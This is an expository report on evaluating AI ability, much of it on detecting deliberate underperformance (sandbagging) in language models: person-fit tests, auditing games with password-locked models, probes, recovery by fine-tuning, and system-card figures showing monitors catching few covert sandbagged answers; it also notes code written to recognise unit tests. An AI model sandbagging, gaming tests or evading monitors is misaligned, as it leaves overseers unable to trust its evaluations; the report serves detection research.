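IRT and the Regan-Haworth model both infer ability from choices of known difficulty. IRT estimates that difficulty from many test takers' answers to the same question. Most chess positions occur only once, so Regan and Haworth use the engine's values for the available moves. Those values also make each decision more informative, because a move that loses 20 centipawns counts differently from one that loses a rook, whereas a typical test gives a near miss and an absurd answer the same score.

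Some versions of IRT allow partial credit, and Regan and Biswas describe their model as an extension of these. They hoped it could eventually score exams without first measuring the questions' difficulty. Someone would still have to assign a value to every wrong answer, which is much harder for a history question than for a chess move.

Difficulty measured on people may carry over to AI systems better than raw percentages suggest. In *FlowBench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and 71.3% of questions about thresholds, such as how many objects are nearby. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, so its lead over people was 7.0 points on relations and 14.3 points on thresholds. *FlowBench* presents the larger lead on thresholds as a sign that people and models have different strengths.

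Under the IRT formula, however, a higher overall ability is enough to explain Astra's scores. With *a* set to 1, the distance between ability and difficulty is ln(P/(1 − P)), which puts the two kinds of question 1.01 units apart for both people and Astra. For Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 89.5% and 80.6%, the gap is 0.72, which suggests a relative strength on thresholds. These calculations are rough because they pool many questions and because the people and the models answered different subsets.

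### Judges outside games

Regan and Biswas note that the true value of a decision can come from design, hindsight or a reasonable authority. Whoever writes an arithmetic test knows the answers by design. A forecast can be graded in hindsight, after the event. A chess engine is an authority, and few other fields have one as far ahead of the people it grades.

Answer keys are quick and inexpensive to apply, but they contain errors. If 3% of the keyed answers are wrong, a system that is always right scores 97%, and one that shares the key's mistakes can score 100%. Errors in the key therefore matter most when systems are nearly perfect. As a safeguard, *FlowBench* rechecked every question that both human participants had missed and found that the key was right each time.

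Programmers usually grade code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Because the tests cover only those inputs, a faulty program can pass, and an AI system may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. A good program can also fail if the tests require a detail that the instructions didn't mention.

Proof checkers are the most reliable way to grade a model's individual steps. They confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones, which is far easier than finding the proof, so a checker can grade an agent far more capable than itself. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, found with the AI model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and the mathematician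 Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions it among recent advances by AI. But a checker tests only the formal statement, so if a conjecture is mistranslated, a valid proof may prove the wrong theorem. Checkers also give no partial credit, so a proof missing one step fails in the same way as nonsense.

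Essays, explanations and advice have no such test, so evaluators often ask a strong language model to grade them. This method is weakest when the agent is better than the judge. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol grade explanations of chess moves from 1 to 5. For correct use of chess ideas, Sol gave its own explanations an average of 3.61 and QUEEN's 2.76, although QUEEN plays more than 600 points better. QUEEN may well describe its moves badly, as Bhaskar and colleagues believe, and Sol had analysis from the chess engine Stockfish to help it. But the low grades could also come from ideas that Sol didn't follow or from a preference for its own style, and one judge's grades can't show which of these causes is responsible.

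Suppose that a judge picks the right answer 80% of the time and each question has three wrong answers. If errors are independent, Guid and Bratko's formula for weak judges gives a measured accuracy of 76% for an agent that is right 95% of the time and 69% for one that is right 85% of the time, which ranks them correctly. But a copy of the judge would get a perfect score because it agrees with the judge on every question, even though it is right only 80% of the time and is the weakest of the three agents.

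Guid and Bratko expected Crafty's errors to cancel out over 37,000 positions, but a judge's preference for a particular system doesn't cancel out over many questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) represents this preference by an error of σ²/n, which doesn't depend on the number of questions. Here σ² measures how much judges differ in which systems they favour, and n is the number of judges.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. In that study, a single judge with unlimited questions had a 0% chance of reaching 0.8 on the benchmark MT-Bench and a 2% chance on AlpacaEval 2. On three of the four benchmarks, two judges with 30 questions did better than one judge could with any number of questions.

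A large group of judges can grade an agent that is better than any one of them. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 speech samples from language learners. The average of all 80 raters' scores had a reliability of about 0.98, but individual raters' correlations with that average were only about 0.6 on average. An automated scorer with a correlation of 0.8 with the group average would therefore be better than a typical rater.

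Nobody could have seen this with a single rater as the reference. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) explains that noise in the reference limits the score of even an ideal system. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reference's reliability. One rater's reliability for fluency was 0.371, so a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of only 0.61. Averaging removes only errors that differ between raters, so if all 80 mark down the same accent, that bias remains in the average.

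### Average, best and consistent performance

A chess rating estimates average performance, which is what a tournament organiser wants to know. Someone who relies on an AI system every day cares more about how often it fails. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the system's best performance matters most, because an attacker can keep trying. An AI agent that breaks into a network in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

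All three can be calculated from the results of *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark based on four decades of satellite images. Each model answered 226 questions three times.

| Model | Average | Right at least once | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 91% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 85% | 77% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 90% | 68% |
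| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 63% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash have the same average score, but DeepSeek Flash gets more questions right at least once and fewer right every time. An ability estimate based on average scores would be the same for both.

Kelly and colleagues tested models' worst-case performance on 544 questions they wrote to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once in four attempts. They succeeded on all four attempts for an average of 86% of families.

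That drop is not very surprising, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed only 89% of the time. We can infer from the low figure that the errors are scattered, since a model that always failed the same 3% of families and never failed the others would still score 97% for consistency. Weaker models varied much more. All 12 representative models solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, but the share they solved every time ranged from 19% to 92%. About 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

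One success in several attempts is useful only if somebody can recognise it. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 999 failed proofs and keep the valid one, but someone with three different answers about a satellite image may not know which is right. Luck also inflates scores that count only the best of several attempts. On a question with four options, random guessing produces at least one right answer in three tries 58% of the time.

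Capability elicitation is mainly concerned with what a system could do under better conditions, which repeating the same test doesn't reveal. In *LLM CHESS*, o4-mini at low effort scored 73% against the random opponent when it had to request the board and the list of legal moves, and 97% when the prompt supplied both. By Elo's formula that is a gain of roughly 400 points, but the figure is very uncertain because there were only 30 games in each condition. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 32% to 63% when GPT-4.1 combined its suggestions with those of a smaller model and gave the final answer. Much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent weakness at chess was therefore probably trouble with the format.

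A tester can prove that a system has a capability by finding one setup in which it succeeds. Failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is missing. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate under those conditions could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The 3% limit applies only to the prompts and tools the tester tried, and only if the system wasn't failing on purpose.

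## Detecting deliberate underperformance

An agent can easily make worse decisions than it is capable of, as when a grandmaster chooses to play like someone rated 1600, so bad decisions don't set an upper limit on its ability. Repeated good decisions do set a lower limit, as long as the agent had no help and hadn't seen the answers in advance, because a player rated 1600 can't choose to play like a grandmaster.

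Suppose a system takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. Guessing gives an average score of 25, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 60 is eight standard deviations above that, so the system must know a good deal of the material. A system that knows nothing would score about 25, but so would an expert who picked letters at random.

A detector therefore can't learn much from a low total and has to look for a pattern of errors that no honest agent of that level would make. Honest weak agents generally do better on easy questions than on hard ones, and when they know nothing they still guess right as often as chance predicts. An agent that fails on purpose may not show these patterns.

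### Players who lose on purpose

A chess player can keep a low rating by making just one terrible move per game, but this raises the average error much more than it lowers the rate of matching the engine's moves. By Regan and Haworth's figures, a player rated 2200 matches the engine's first choice on 49.4% of moves, with an average scaled error of 0.089. If the player deliberately makes a move that loses five pawns' worth of value from an even position once every 30 moves, the match rate falls only to about 47.8%, which is normal for someone rated just over 2000. The average error rises to about 0.146, which is worse than that of a player rated 1600.

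An honest 1600 player makes many small errors as well as large ones and matches the engine on only 44% of moves, about 4 percentage points less than a stronger player deliberately performing at that level. Establishing this difference at three standard deviations would take roughly 50 games. A player can also lose deliberately by resigning a good position or letting the clock run out, which leaves no bad move to grade. The evidence is then the gap between the quality of the moves and the results.

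The US Chess Federation limits how far established players can lower their ratings by losing deliberately, without having to prove intent. It sets a floor for each player's rating, normally 200 to 300 points below their highest rating. The rule relies on past good results because they are harder to fake than recent bad ones.

### Scoring below chance

Clinicians face the same problem with people who may be feigning an impairment, for example to get compensation after an accident. One method is the forced-choice test, in which every question has two options and the person must guess if they don't know. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that someone who has really lost the memory or sense in question will be right about half the time, so anyone who scores well below half must know many of the answers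 in order to avoid them. A person guessing on 100 questions scores 35 or less in only about one in 570 tests.

The clinical review *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats a score significantly below chance as the decisive sign of malingering (feigning for gain). Scores below a test's usual cut-off but far above chance are much harder to interpret. Clinicians also use tests that look difficult but are so easy that people with real impairments mostly pass. The Test of Memory Malingering combines this idea with forced choice, according to *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*.

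In laboratory studies, forced-choice tests have caught only 40 to 60% of people told to fake poor performance, while correctly clearing about 95% of people who weren't faking. The fakers they miss have worked out how the test detects faking. About 40% of fakers mostly choose wrong answers, but 45 to 50% mix right and wrong answers to stay near chance.

Orthey and colleagues looked for signs that people were deliberately mixing right and wrong answers. They asked 73 students to feign red-green colour blindness while picking the green square out of two, 100 times. People who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%, which over 100 answers is about two standard deviations too many switches. Counting the switches gave a 69% chance of ranking a randomly chosen feigner as more suspicious than a simulated guesser, compared with 50% for a useless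 test.

For half of the students, some squares were also fainter than others. The faintness makes no difference to someone who can't tell red from green, but a feigner may believe that it should. Among these 36 students, 28% gave answers significantly related to how faint the squares were, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. Testing for this false belief about the impairment may be more useful than looking at the total score, though it still missed most feigners.

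The way scores change with difficulty can also reveal deliberate underperformance. In a study that Orthey and colleagues cite, malingerers scored below chance on easy questions and closer to chance on hard ones, whereas honest performance falls as questions get harder. In one case, a patient had to recognise a five-digit number after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15, while a five-year-old scored above chance at all three.

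Below-chance tests are less sensitive when questions have more answer options, as they usually do in AI benchmarks. With two options, a guesser has a less than 1% chance of getting seven questions in a row wrong. With ten options, the chance doesn't fall below 1% until 44 questions in a row.

### Small models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical method on three small language models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Each model answered 2,000 ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. In one condition, Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. For comparison, Cacioli repeated about a third of the questions in each subject, asking for the answer least likely to be correct. The table shows accuracy in psychology, with chance at 10%.

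| Model | Normal instruction | Told to underperform | Told to choose the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.2% | 61.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.6% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 62.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% |

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance when the model was told to underperform, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the three models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction, so the result is weak evidence about what a more capable model would do. Their scores in the last column show that they could avoid right answers when told exactly how.

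When instructed to do badly, Llama underperformed mainly by favouring certain answer letters, whatever the options contained. It chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

The order of the options in the benchmark might have caused this, so Cacioli repeated the experiment with the options rotated. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) measures how evenly a model uses the ten letters by the entropy of its answers:

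entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 10

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use letter i. The entropy is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally, 0.30 if it splits its answers equally between two, and 0 if it always picks the same one. When Llama was told to underperform, its entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose E for 51.2% of answers in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, so it was favoring the option's position rather than its text.

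Individual answers were less predictable. Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% Cacioli had set in advance as the standard for a purely positional rule. Some knowledge also still affected its choices. With the options rotated, it chose E 72.1% of the time when E was right. If E was right for a tenth of the questions, it must have chosen E only about 47% of the time when E was wrong.

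A bias towards certain answer letters can also produce a misleading below-chance score. When the right answer was A, Llama scored only 4.3%, but a system that always chose E without reading the questions would have scored zero on them. A tester needs to spread the right answers evenly over the letters before treating a below-chance score as evidence of knowledge.

Entropy takes little compute and can be calculated from the answers alone. A system that gets nearly everything right must have almost the same entropy as the answer key, but weaker systems may choose some letters more often for reasons other than deliberate underperformance, and Cacioli doesn't know how often that would cause false positives. The drop in entropy appeared in one small model under one explicit instruction. A model that chose plausible wrong answers would spread them over all the letters and show no drop.

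### Person-fit and shifts in ability

Person-fit measures how well a system's pattern of answers agrees with the probabilities that item response theory (IRT) gives for its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a standard statistic called l_z:

l = sum of ln(probability of each observed outcome)

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

An improbable pattern of right and wrong answers gives a strongly negative l_z. Suppose a test has five easy questions, which a system of the estimated ability gets right 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. Different patterns can all give the expected total of 5, so a z-score based on the total doesn't distinguish them.

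| Easy questions right | Hard questions right | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | −5.3 |

An honest system of this ability would be very unlikely to produce the third record, but a more capable system could readily produce it by deliberately failing some of the easy questions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on 196 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which refusing counts as the right answer. They told the models that this was an evaluation and that they should be as cautious as possible, so the models were hiding their usual readiness to comply rather than a skill. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the catch rates might differ on tests of capability.

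The instruction came in three versions: a plain one, one with a persona and one with an incentive. It applied to every prompt (uniform sandbagging), only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest (targeted), or only to prompts with a trigger phrase (triggered). A run was suspicious if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cut-off that flags 10% of 171 models answering normally. The person-fit test flagged these numbers of runs:

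| Instruction | Targeted | Triggered | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Selective sandbagging is easy to catch because the affected answers don't fit the rest. Uniform sandbagging changes all the answers together, much as a real difference in ability would. Under the plain and persona instructions, the test flagged only 18 to 20% of uniform runs, not far above the 10% of honest runs it flagged.

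Uniform sandbagging shows up instead as a shift in estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 prompts and compared the result with its earlier estimate. They flagged any shift larger than the smallest one a 40-prompt test can detect. The median shift was 1.69 units for uniform sandbagging, but only 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective kinds. A shift of 1.69 equals about 290 Elo points and would raise the chance of refusing a typical request from 50% to 84%.

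The ability test caught 84% of uniform runs. Flagging a run if it failed either test caught 94 to 97% of each kind of run, but the false-positive rate must then be at least 10%, the rate for the person-fit test alone. If 2% of models sandbag, a test that catches 95% of them and flags 10% of honest models would be wrong about 84% of the models it flags. The methods are therefore better for choosing which models to examine further than for concluding that a model is sandbagging.

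Person-fit can also flag honest models with uneven skills. A model trained heavily in advanced chemistry but little in everyday arithmetic may pass hard questions and fail easy ones. A model trained very differently from the others in the sample may look suspicious for that reason alone.

### The auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers prompted models to sandbag and knew which ones they had prompted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, reports a more realistic test. A red team trained five language models, two of which hid some of their ability unless the input contained a password. The researchers used the password to confirm that the ability was still there. A blue team then had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

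Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task. Oak sandbagged only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The other three models were honest, though some had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training the models, and 80 for a second phase in which it could train them. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model.

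| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The scoring rule probably led the team to exaggerate its probabilities, but that doesn't explain why it ranked Cedar the least suspicious of the five.

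Behaviour was the least useful evidence. The blue team and its AI tools searched transcripts for mistakes that looked deliberate, but Cedar's errors resembled those of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Person-fit tests would probably miss Cedar too, because they detect patterns that no honest agent would produce, and an honest but weaker agent could have made Cedar's errors.

The same evidence also made honest models look like sandbaggers. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and mistook ordinary incompetence for sandbagging, even though the team had the original Llama-3.1-8B for comparison. In a trial game with simpler models, reading transcripts had caught one of the two sandbaggers without any false positives. Detectors are generally less reliable against models built to evade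 them.

The blue team also gave models examples and sixteen system prompts to see whether their scores would jump. Oak improved by 8 percentage points on capture-the-flag tasks, which correctly made the team suspicious. But some honest models improved more than Cedar, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task, such as Bible verses.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, gave better evidence. The team trained them to detect when a model had been told to be dishonest. They scored Cedar high on many tasks, and higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on this result.

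That caution was partly justified. The probes also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and on Oak they couldn't distinguish sandbagging from normal answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly between kinds of deception.

### Recovering hidden ability

Further training was the most useful method. The blue team gave a model one correct solution to a task, trained it repeatedly on that solution and kept the version with the highest score. Cedar's scores rose strongly on several kinds of task, which made the team almost certain that Cedar was sandbagging. The scores passed the level Cedar reached with its password, which the team didn't have during the game. The team ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag tasks, but when Taylor and colleagues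 did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

A single example presumably can't teach a model graduate-level science, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. But the size of the improvement is a poor measure of how much the model was hiding. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from something else. Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the result.

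Honest models improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always played the same way, so they only needed to repeat the moves in the example.

These gains are false positives only if the tester wants to know whether a model was sandbagging. A tester who wants to know what the model can do can use the higher score as a new lower bound on its ability after light training. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the task to remove possible sandbagging, even though this training is less reliable for detecting sandbagging.

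The solution had to come from the same task. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests helped with neither. Testers therefore need at least one correct solution, which may be hard to get when they are testing whether a system can do something that no person or earlier model has done.

Testers can also intervene inside the model. In earlier work from 2024, researchers added random noise to a model's weights, which sometimes disrupted the sandbagging more than the underlying ability. Taylor and colleagues tried a related method after the game and found that it might approach the results of training, but only with great effort and some false positives.

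More recent methods, known as grafting, replace a small part of a model's internal activity with the values it has when the model answers honestly. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), grafting recovered 90 to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, while a random replacement recovered none. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that changing a single layer worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

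These figures are impressive, but in both studies the researchers had installed the sandbagging themselves, so they knew the models had hidden ability and could check whether they had recovered all of it. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading language models could selectively underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge when prompted to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that such underperformance has become harder to detect. When told to underperform on WMDP, a four-option multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. That is far above the 25% expected from guessing and looks like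 the ordinary score of a weaker model.

OpenAI also had a second model read the written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the models were told to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of the questions Sol failed on purpose, but less than 11% of those Astra failed on purpose. The first layer of OpenAI's actual monitoring system caught almost none of either model's deliberate failures on WMDP, even without instructions to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

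Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. When OpenAI told it to sandbag and mentioned that its reasoning was monitored, but didn't ask it to avoid detection, it didn't hide what it was doing.

Anthropic states in a 2026 system card that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. The strength of this evidence depends on how much sandbagging the monitoring would have caught. If a monitor catches 11% of cases, a model that sandbags on ten separate occasions has a 31% chance of never being caught.

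### What to compare an ability with

Detecting a shift in ability requires a baseline of honest performance, and often there isn't one. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives this as a reason why sandbagging, which is defined relative to a capability that may be unknown, is harder to detect than other misbehaviour. The same problem arises in chess when a player has thrown games for a year. The player's rating reflects those losses, so further deliberate losses don't look unusual. When the player does try to win, the moves look too good for the rating, and a test for computer help may flag them.

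Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used each model's earlier results as the baseline. This works if the model was tested before it had a reason or an instruction to sandbag. It can't help with a new model's first test, and if the model was already sandbagging in the earlier tests, its ability will appear unchanged.

Developers can also check versions of a model from different stages of training. According to the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals or signs of sandbagging. The transcripts came from the final model, two partly trained versions and a "helpful-only" version, which is normally one without the training to refuse harmful requests. The post expresses doubt that a model hiding its abilities would reliably reveal this in its visible reasoning.

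The scores of partly trained versions of a model could also serve as baselines. If one of these versions did much better on a dangerous task than the final model, the developer would have good reason to investigate. But later training can also weaken a skill by accident, and a tendency to underperform deliberately that appeared early would affect every version.

A tester can also compare a model's scores under two descriptions of the same test. *Propensities Please* uses a plain condition and one in which the model learns that a high score would lead to some of its capabilities being removed. A fall from 84.8% to 68.9% would be 3.8 standard deviations with 200 questions in each condition, but only 1.9 with 50. The comparison fails if the model sandbags in both conditions, for example because it recognises the plain version as a test too.

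A model's other abilities provide a rougher baseline. If models that are good at ordinary biology are usually good at questions about dangerous viruses, a model that excels at ordinary biology but fails the virus questions is worth investigating. But its developer may have deliberately left the dangerous material out of the training data, and a model that sandbagged on both subjects would show no gap.

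Without a baseline, a tester can still try to put an upper limit on the score. OpenAI does this for open refusals by counting each one as a correct answer. On 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, this raises Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the expert level of 80%. But the adjustment covers only refusals that OpenAI can recognise. A deliberately wrong answer still counts as wrong, so the model's true ability could be higher than 90%.

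## Attributing an output to a stronger model

Work that is too good for its supposed author may have come from a stronger one. An investigator can check whether the work exceeds the author's known level (a quality test) or whether it resembles the work of a particular other source (an identity test).

Regan's test for computer help is based on the quality of a player's moves, and the same reasoning works outside chess. Suppose a student who normally gets 60% of questions right answers 45 out of 50 correctly. The expected number is 30, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the z-score is 4.3. The student probably had help, but the z-score can't show whether it came from a friend, a leaked answer key or one of a dozen AI models. The z-score will also be too high if the student has improved since the 60% was measured, as happens with underrated juniors in chess. Quality is even weaker evidence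 when the supposed author is an AI company's latest model, because new models are usually better than the ones they replace.

Testing whether an output came from a particular source doesn't require knowing the author's skill level. Suppose that in 20 positions two chess engines prefer different moves of equal value, and a player always chooses one of the two. If both moves look equally natural, an unaided player will choose the first engine's move about half the time, and will choose it in at least 18 of the 20 positions only about once in 5,000 such sets. Because the moves are equally good, the choices can't be used to estimate the player's strength. But the investigator needs samples from the suspected source and an estimate of how often honest authors resemble it by chance.

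### Services that run a different model

Many companies sell access to language models over the internet. Customers see only the replies, so a provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model to generate some of them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family and a retrained version of the advertised model. Since the substitute is usually weaker, a quality test would look for replies too poor to have come from the advertised model.

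Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both kinds of test with the safety benchmarks they had used to study sandbagging. Their quality test, which estimated a model's ability from 40 questions, could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of eight benchmarks. The other 41 pairs were too close in ability to distinguish on any of the eight, but the paired models' graded answers still differed on a median of 1,052 out of about 5,000 questions.

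Two equally able models can differ on many questions because ability determines roughly how many questions a model gets right, not which ones. If each has an 88% chance on every question and their errors are independent, one will be right and the other wrong on 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%, of the questions, which is about 1,070 out of 5,067. Differences in training presumably determine which questions each model gets wrong, and most of these errors recur when the tester repeats the questions. On one benchmark with stable grading, models' results changed between runs on a median of 2.8% of questions.

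The identity test uses this stability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked each of 16 services 500 selected questions and matched the new answers to stored answers from known models. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The test also did not separate two catalogue entries whose answers matched each other more than either entry's answers matched its own on repeated runs, so both names probably belong to the same model.

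The stored answers are the baseline, so they must come from the genuine model. The tester also needs to know how much a model's results vary when nothing has changed. On TruthfulQA, where a slight change of wording can push an answer across the grading threshold, the median self-disagreement was 25%. One service differed from its own answers of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions, although its normal variation was about 2.0%. Its behaviour had clearly changed, but the cause could be an update, new settings or a different model.

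The test is much weaker if the provider mixes two models. If a service sends 10% of requests to a substitute that would change 21% of the results, only about 2% of all results change. That is less than the share that usually changes when the same model is run again, even with stable grading.

### Auditing the text of the replies

Other audits examine the text of the replies, which contains more information than a grade. Model Equality Testing (2024) compares a service's replies with replies from a genuine copy of the model. It uses the same kind of calculation as Turk and Polson's comparison of a player's old and new games, but measures similarity by checking whether two texts match at each position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply among replies that the auditor generates with the genuine model. If the service runs the genuine model,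 every rank should be equally likely.

Honest providers complicate both methods because they run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these differences from substitution. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model over each reply and measures each word's surprise as −ln(probability). Each reply then gets a z-score that compares its total surprise with the expected total, much as Regan's z-score compares engine matches with the expected number.

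Changing the temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero. Replies from another model may still stand out, so the auditor counts the replies with a z-score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the auditor simulates audits of the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chooses a limit that the count exceeds at most 5% of the time in each configuration.

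An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees. The table shows how often it detected the main substitute for each of two advertised models. The substitute was Qwen's previous release for Qwen3.8-27B and a cheaper Gemma model for Gemma-4-31B.

| Advertised model and type of reply | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted | 10% substituted, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short replies | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
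| Qwen, ordinary replies | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma, short replies | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, ordinary replies | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Longer replies help because they contain more words to score. At 10% substitution, the two earlier methods detected nothing in the short-reply tests, but TokenRhythm had adapted both and was comparing them with its own product. Its own method never detected 10% substitution in ordinary replies, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release run on the developer's platform. With 200 requests, it detected the same release from another provider 69% of the time, so detection can depend heavily on how the substitute is run.

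Across 26 services that appeared to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, so a single positive result is a reason to test again. The method also requires the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT, so auditors of those models have to rely on stored answers or similar comparisons. A provider who recognises the audit questions can defeat any of these methods by sending those questions to the genuine model.

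### Models trained on another model's outputs

A developer can improve a model (the student) by training it on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. The student is more capable afterwards, so it is fair to credit it with its answers, and the dispute is over where the ability came from.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They give both versions text from several possible teachers and measure each version's loss, which is the average surprise per word. The score for each possible teacher is

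score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the student

Suppose the student's loss on teacher A's text falls from 1.10 to 0.80, and its loss on teacher B's text falls from 0.55 to 0.50. The student predicts B's text better, but A is the more likely teacher because its score is 0.30 and B's is only 0.05. An auditor without the student's earlier version would probably choose B just because its text is simple.

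Rawat and colleagues trained small students on about 1,000 answers each and kept the 19 that had improved. Their method picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. In a separate test with one student, 32 training answers were enough to identify the teacher. For seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the method also picked the right teacher out of ten candidates.

Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder and requires a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up. A threshold that gave the correct answer in 85.5% of the controlled tests did so in only 53.6% of tests on the public models. The size of the lead depends strongly on the teacher. When the auditors set the threshold without examples from the true teacher and then removed that teacher from the candidates, they wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of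 19 cases.

The earlier version is the appropriate baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can ruin the test. In one comparison, using a version that hadn't been trained to follow instructions reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%. The amount of text is less of a problem, since about 200 test questions are enough.

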